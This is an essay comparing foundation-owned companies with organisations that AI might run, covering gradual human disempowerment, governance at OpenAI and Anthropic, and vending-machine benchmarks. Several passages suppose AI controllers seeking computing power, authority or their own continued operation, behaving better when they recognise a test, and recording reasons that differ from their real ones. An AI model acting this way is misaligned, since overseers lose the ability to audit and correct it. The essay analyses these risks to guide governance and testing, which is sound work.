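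A company that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers may beat one that waits for human approval, so managers who insist on keeping control lose out to those who don't. Control can pass to AI this way without any AI system planning it. In the milder version, people stay well off while less and less economic activity has anything to do with them. In the severe version, they can no longer afford basic necessities.

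*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the risk as unintentional, involving many AI systems and no single decisive event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for essential tasks, the argument would be much weaker.

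This fear is broader than the worry about foundations. The companies in it may still have ordinary shareholders, and competition drives people out of the decisions. Economists have nearly the opposite worry about foundation-owned companies, that nobody can compete for control of them. The record of foundations therefore bears on only one part of the fear, whether an organisation keeps serving its purpose when its controllers answer to no owner. That part would matter most if some AI systems came to "effectively own themselves", which Kulveit and colleagues think is possible.

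### The counterexample, step by step

1. The claim to test is that controllers with no owners above them and no personal claim on the profit always come to run an organisation for its own growth, its security or its insiders.
2. The directors of industrial foundations are controllers of this kind, and most of their boards choose their own successors.
3. Some of these foundations have controlled large companies for generations, and still make growing grants, pay their directors modestly and replace managers who fall behind.
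4. The claim is therefore false, because control without owners can stay on course for a very long time.
5. It does not follow that drift is rare, because nobody has a full list of past foundations and what became of them.
6. Nor does it follow that other controllers would behave as well, because people ran all these foundations, under conditions that an AI-run organisation might lack.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's large reserves fit its charter, which calls for security, and its grants have grown. A critic of step 3 could still call the reserves drift, but then it is hard to see what record would count against the claim of drift.

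The critic could also reply that drift takes longer, and that reply is harder to dismiss. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes an arrangement that worked quietly for about two decades and then broke down. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let a self-perpetuating group of directors guard the company's social mission. In 2021 these directors decided to end sales in Israel by not renewing a licence. After a long fight, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the right to sell the ice cream there permanently. This was more a dispute over the mission than a case of directors serving themselves, but it shows that a long calm period doesn't rule out a later breakdown.

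Step 5 matters because studies of surviving foundations leave out the failures. Suppose 100 founders set up foundations and 40 of these drift. If 30 of the 40 later lose their companies, along with 10 of the other 60, a researcher who studies the survivors will find 10 drifting foundations among 60, a rate of 17 percent instead of the true 40 percent. As in the profitability studies, the error could also go the other way.

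### Conditions that AI might change

Most of the present safeguards would remain if an AI system managed a company under a human board. The case is harder if AI also makes the board's decisions, even if people still formally approve them.

The nondistribution constraint works because money is what human directors would be most tempted to take. An AI system probably has no use for a salary. If it came to want anything for itself, it would more likely want computing power, wider authority or its own continued operation, and a company can pay for all of these as ordinary business expenses. It could value such perquisites as much as a person values cash, and nonprofit status would then no longer reassure customers as it does in Glaeser and Shleifer's model.

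Human directors also have reputations to lose, and courts can hold them liable. Reputation is an imperfect check, since the chief executive who left Novo Nordisk under pressure is about to chair another foundation's company. An AI system has no career or savings to lose, but its developer has a reputation, and the law could make the developer, or whoever installed the system, pay for breaches of duty. Without such a rule, anyone able to prevent a breach might lose nothing when one occurs. Different foundation boards also make different mistakes, whereas if thousands of organisations used the same AI model, a single flaw could affect them all.

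A supervisory authority could enforce a charter against an AI controller much as it does now against trustees, and replacing software may be easier than removing a stubborn trustee. But these authorities mostly check whether a board has obeyed the law, and an AI system with a good grasp of law could do almost anything within a loosely worded charter. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee closely. They also argue that a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have little incentive to represent its citizens, so the authority might not want to intervene. The AI controller would then follow the charter only as far as its training led it to.

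Customers can leave a wasteful foundation-owned company, and they could leave a wasteful AI-run one too. But this pressure doesn't stop a company from putting its own growth first. Suppose two AI-run companies start at the same size and both earn 8 percent a year on their assets. One gives half its profit to the cause in its charter, and the other reinvests everything. After 50 years the first is 7 times its original size and the second is 47 times, so the second holds 87 percent of their combined assets. Most of the wealth now belongs to the company that put its own growth first, even though neither company changed its goals.

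The same arithmetic applies to foundations that give little away, yet they control only a tiny fraction of the world's companies. One reason is that each needs a founder willing to give up a fortune. If anyone could set up an AI-run company cheaply and leave it to grow, that limit would disappear.

An AI-run company could still sell shares and borrow, and its investors and lenders would watch the results. Their scrutiny would help limit waste, but it would do much less to protect a purpose that costs money, because investors want profit. A company that financed all its growth from its own earnings would not face even this scrutiny. AI systems might also manage the funds that hold the shares, in which case the investors' scrutiny would also come from AI.

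Staff may be the most important check that an organisation run by AI would lose, as events at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggest. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. When an executive protested that the board could not have a duty to let the company die, a director answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Over 90 percent of the 770 employees then threatened to leave, probably for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Five days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of its members left.

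Scholars disagree about whether it was good that OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to quit. Hwang and Lund think the employees protected the company's purpose from a misguided board. Fried and Reiter think firing Altman backfired, because he stayed and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety later left. The employees may also have had mixed motives, since OpenAI could pay them partly in equity. On either reading, they overruled a board that no investor could remove. If the workers were copies of the AI system that ran the company, they could not quit, so this check on the board would be missing.

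Founders usually gave foundations companies that were already successful, and could choose people they knew well as the first directors. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, managers hand decisions to AI because their competitors do. Even if an AI controller behaved exactly like a foundation's board, a new or failing company under its control could not be expected to match the average foundation-owned company's profits.

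None of these conditions seems essential on its own. Bosch has hardly any outside shareholders, and Norway's savings banks did well without an admired founder. This suggests that the conditions can partly substitute for one another. An organisation run entirely by AI could lose most of them at once, and researchers have not studied any foundation in that position.

### Why AI controllers might do better

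Human controllers have weaknesses that an AI system might not share. Hershey's trustees had to decide on a sale while their chairman was receiving death threats. Tata's trustees are fighting one another, and directors in a small country like Denmark may go easy on old colleagues. An AI controller would have no friends to protect or retirement to plan for. If nobody altered it, it could apply a charter the same way for a century, while a board that chooses its own members changes a little with each new one.

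An AI controller might also be easier to audit. An auditor could keep a full record of the controller's decisions and rerun any of them with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a human board meeting. If the controller approves an acquisition that enlarges its own company but rejects an equally good investment that does not, something is wrong. A founder could also test the controller on thousands of invented cases before giving it any power, to see whether it finds an excuse to build up reserves every time.

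These advantages depend on the tests and records being reliable. A system may behave better when it recognises a test, and the reasons it records may not be the ones that produced its decision. Auditors would need a way to check for both problems before relying on the tests or the records.

Following a charter more closely can also do harm as well as good. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter requires a stable basis for the business and sets no upper limit on reserves. An AI controller that pursued this aim literally and very skilfully might hoard far more than any human board has. Human directors enjoy giving money away, which makes them less inclined to hoard. A founder who wanted an AI board would therefore be wise to write down limits that earlier founders left to good sense, such as a maximum reserve and a minimum payout.

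### OpenAI, Anthropic and the foundation tradition

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, both give a group that appoints its own members power over investors. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* divides nonprofit-controlled companies into two types, which is useful for comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with older cases. An income-generating company, such as Novo Nordisk or Rolex, earns money that its owner spends on good causes. A socially oriented company, such as a fair-trade firm, pursues a good cause through the business itself, even when this reduces profit.

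In *Is It Really About Purpose?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), Eldar and Ørberg use this distinction to dispute Hwang and Lund's broader theory of purpose. They argue that such accounts often oversimplify what nonprofit owners do. They think Novo Nordisk maximises the value of its cash flows much as its competitors do, and that the foundation serves its purpose when it spends the money.

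The distinction also limits what the evidence on profitability can show. Good profits are a sign that control without owners is working in an income-generating company, but in a socially oriented one they may be a sign that the company is dropping its mission to please investors. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* calls this "amoral drift" and argues that the usual tools of corporate governance will keep failing to prevent it at OpenAI and Anthropic. Comparing companies' return on assets would not help to settle whether that is right.

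The table shows how the two companies were governed in spring 2026, according to Fried and Reiter.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling body | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Who chooses its members | Its sitting directors | Its sitting trustees, after consulting the company |
| Its share of the company's capital | 26%, plus a right to more if the company's value reaches a set level | None |
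| Its power over the company's board | Appoints every director | Appoints four of the seven directors |
| Its power over safety decisions | A committee can stop the release of a model | No separate veto |
| Investors' power to resist | Two thirds of the other votes can remove up to a third of the directors in a year | A large majority of shareholders, of undisclosed size, can change the trust |

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and started taking investors in 2019, with a cap on their profits. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made this rule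 a condition of not opposing the change.

The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth roughly $130 billion after the restructuring, according to HistPhil (2025). Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, explains that the foundation still counts as a public charity. It is therefore exempt from the US limit on business holdings and from the 5 percent payout rule, which would require it to pay out about $6.5 billion a year. It has announced a first commitment of $25 billion to health, disease research and protection against AI risks, but like the large Danish foundations, it can largely decide how fast to give.

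Eldar and Ørberg think OpenAI's restructuring has moved it towards the Danish model. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they argue that OpenAI is now mainly an income-generating company, while Anthropic remains socially oriented. Fried and Reiter see less resemblance. They argue that the foundations behind Novo Nordisk and Hershey need their companies' money, whereas OpenAI's mission may require its directors to give up profit. The older companies' good record should therefore not reassure OpenAI's investors.

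The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Fried and Reiter describe what OpenAI's directors have the power to do, while Eldar and Ørberg describe what they have an incentive to do. Fried and Reiter themselves expect that the directors may be tempted to put profit or growth first in the short run. But Fried and Reiter go too far in ruling out severe conflict at Novo Nordisk, where the foundation replaced most of the board over other shareholders' objections.

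OpenAI's foundation is also very close to its company by the standards of the Danish research. All but one of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board. Danish law bars a company's managers from appointing the foundation's directors, but Altman, who still runs OpenAI, sits on the foundation's board, which appoints its own members. As one safeguard, the chair of the safety committee may not sit on the company's board.

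Other scholars doubt that the safeguards will work. Alexandra Andhov, a law professor, says in the University of Auckland's *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit* (2026) that they exist on paper but are "not strong enough". The paper she discusses there points to OpenAI's deal to provide AI to the American military as a sign that a focus on revenue raises the risk of drift from its mission. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, thinks the new structure does create friction, but in response to the wrong events. The military contract is weak evidence by itself, because a mission to benefit all of humanity is broad enough to justify taking or refusing it. That breadth would also make it hard for a regulator to show that the board had broken its charter.

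Anthropic looks more like Bosch, where the body that votes has almost no claim on the profits. But Bosch has almost no outside investors, while Anthropic has raised tens of billions of dollars. The trust's four directors make up only 57 percent of the board, and some decisions may need 61 percent, or the consent of a particular director whom investors appoint. Hwang and Lund doubt that the trust can protect the mission where it conflicts with shareholders' interests, partly because a large enough majority of shareholders can rewrite the trust's rules. Eldar and Ørberg think this power is meant for extreme circumstances. Since the required majority is secret, outsiders cannot tell how secure the trustees are.

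### Experiments with AI-run businesses

Researchers have also let AI models run small simulated businesses. *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave each model a vending machine to stock and manage, and scored it on its final net worth (cash plus the wholesale value of unsold goods). For comparison, one person did the same task for five hours. Results varied widely between runs, and even some of the best models occasionally sold nothing. Those models are now long out of date, so their mistakes are mostly of historical interest.

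*AutoVend* (2026) is a larger test of the same kind. An AI model runs 20 machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 in cash, empty shelves and a catalogue of 1,372 products. It has to order stock, wait for deliveries, refill the machines, and pay for labour and warehouse space. Its instructions are to finish with the highest possible net assets.

Both tests measure whether a model can run a business competently over a long period. Neither rewards paying money out, and a model that gave half its profit to charity would score lower. A model that keeps everything is therefore following its instructions rather than drifting.

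A test of drift would need a charter, which could say, for example, that the business exists to fund a clinic and that the model should pay out the profit each quarter after keeping a "reasonable" reserve. Researchers could then simulate the business for many years and compare the reserve with what its risks require. Varying whether the model expects an audit would be especially informative, because it would show whether the clinic gets less money when the model doesn't expect one.
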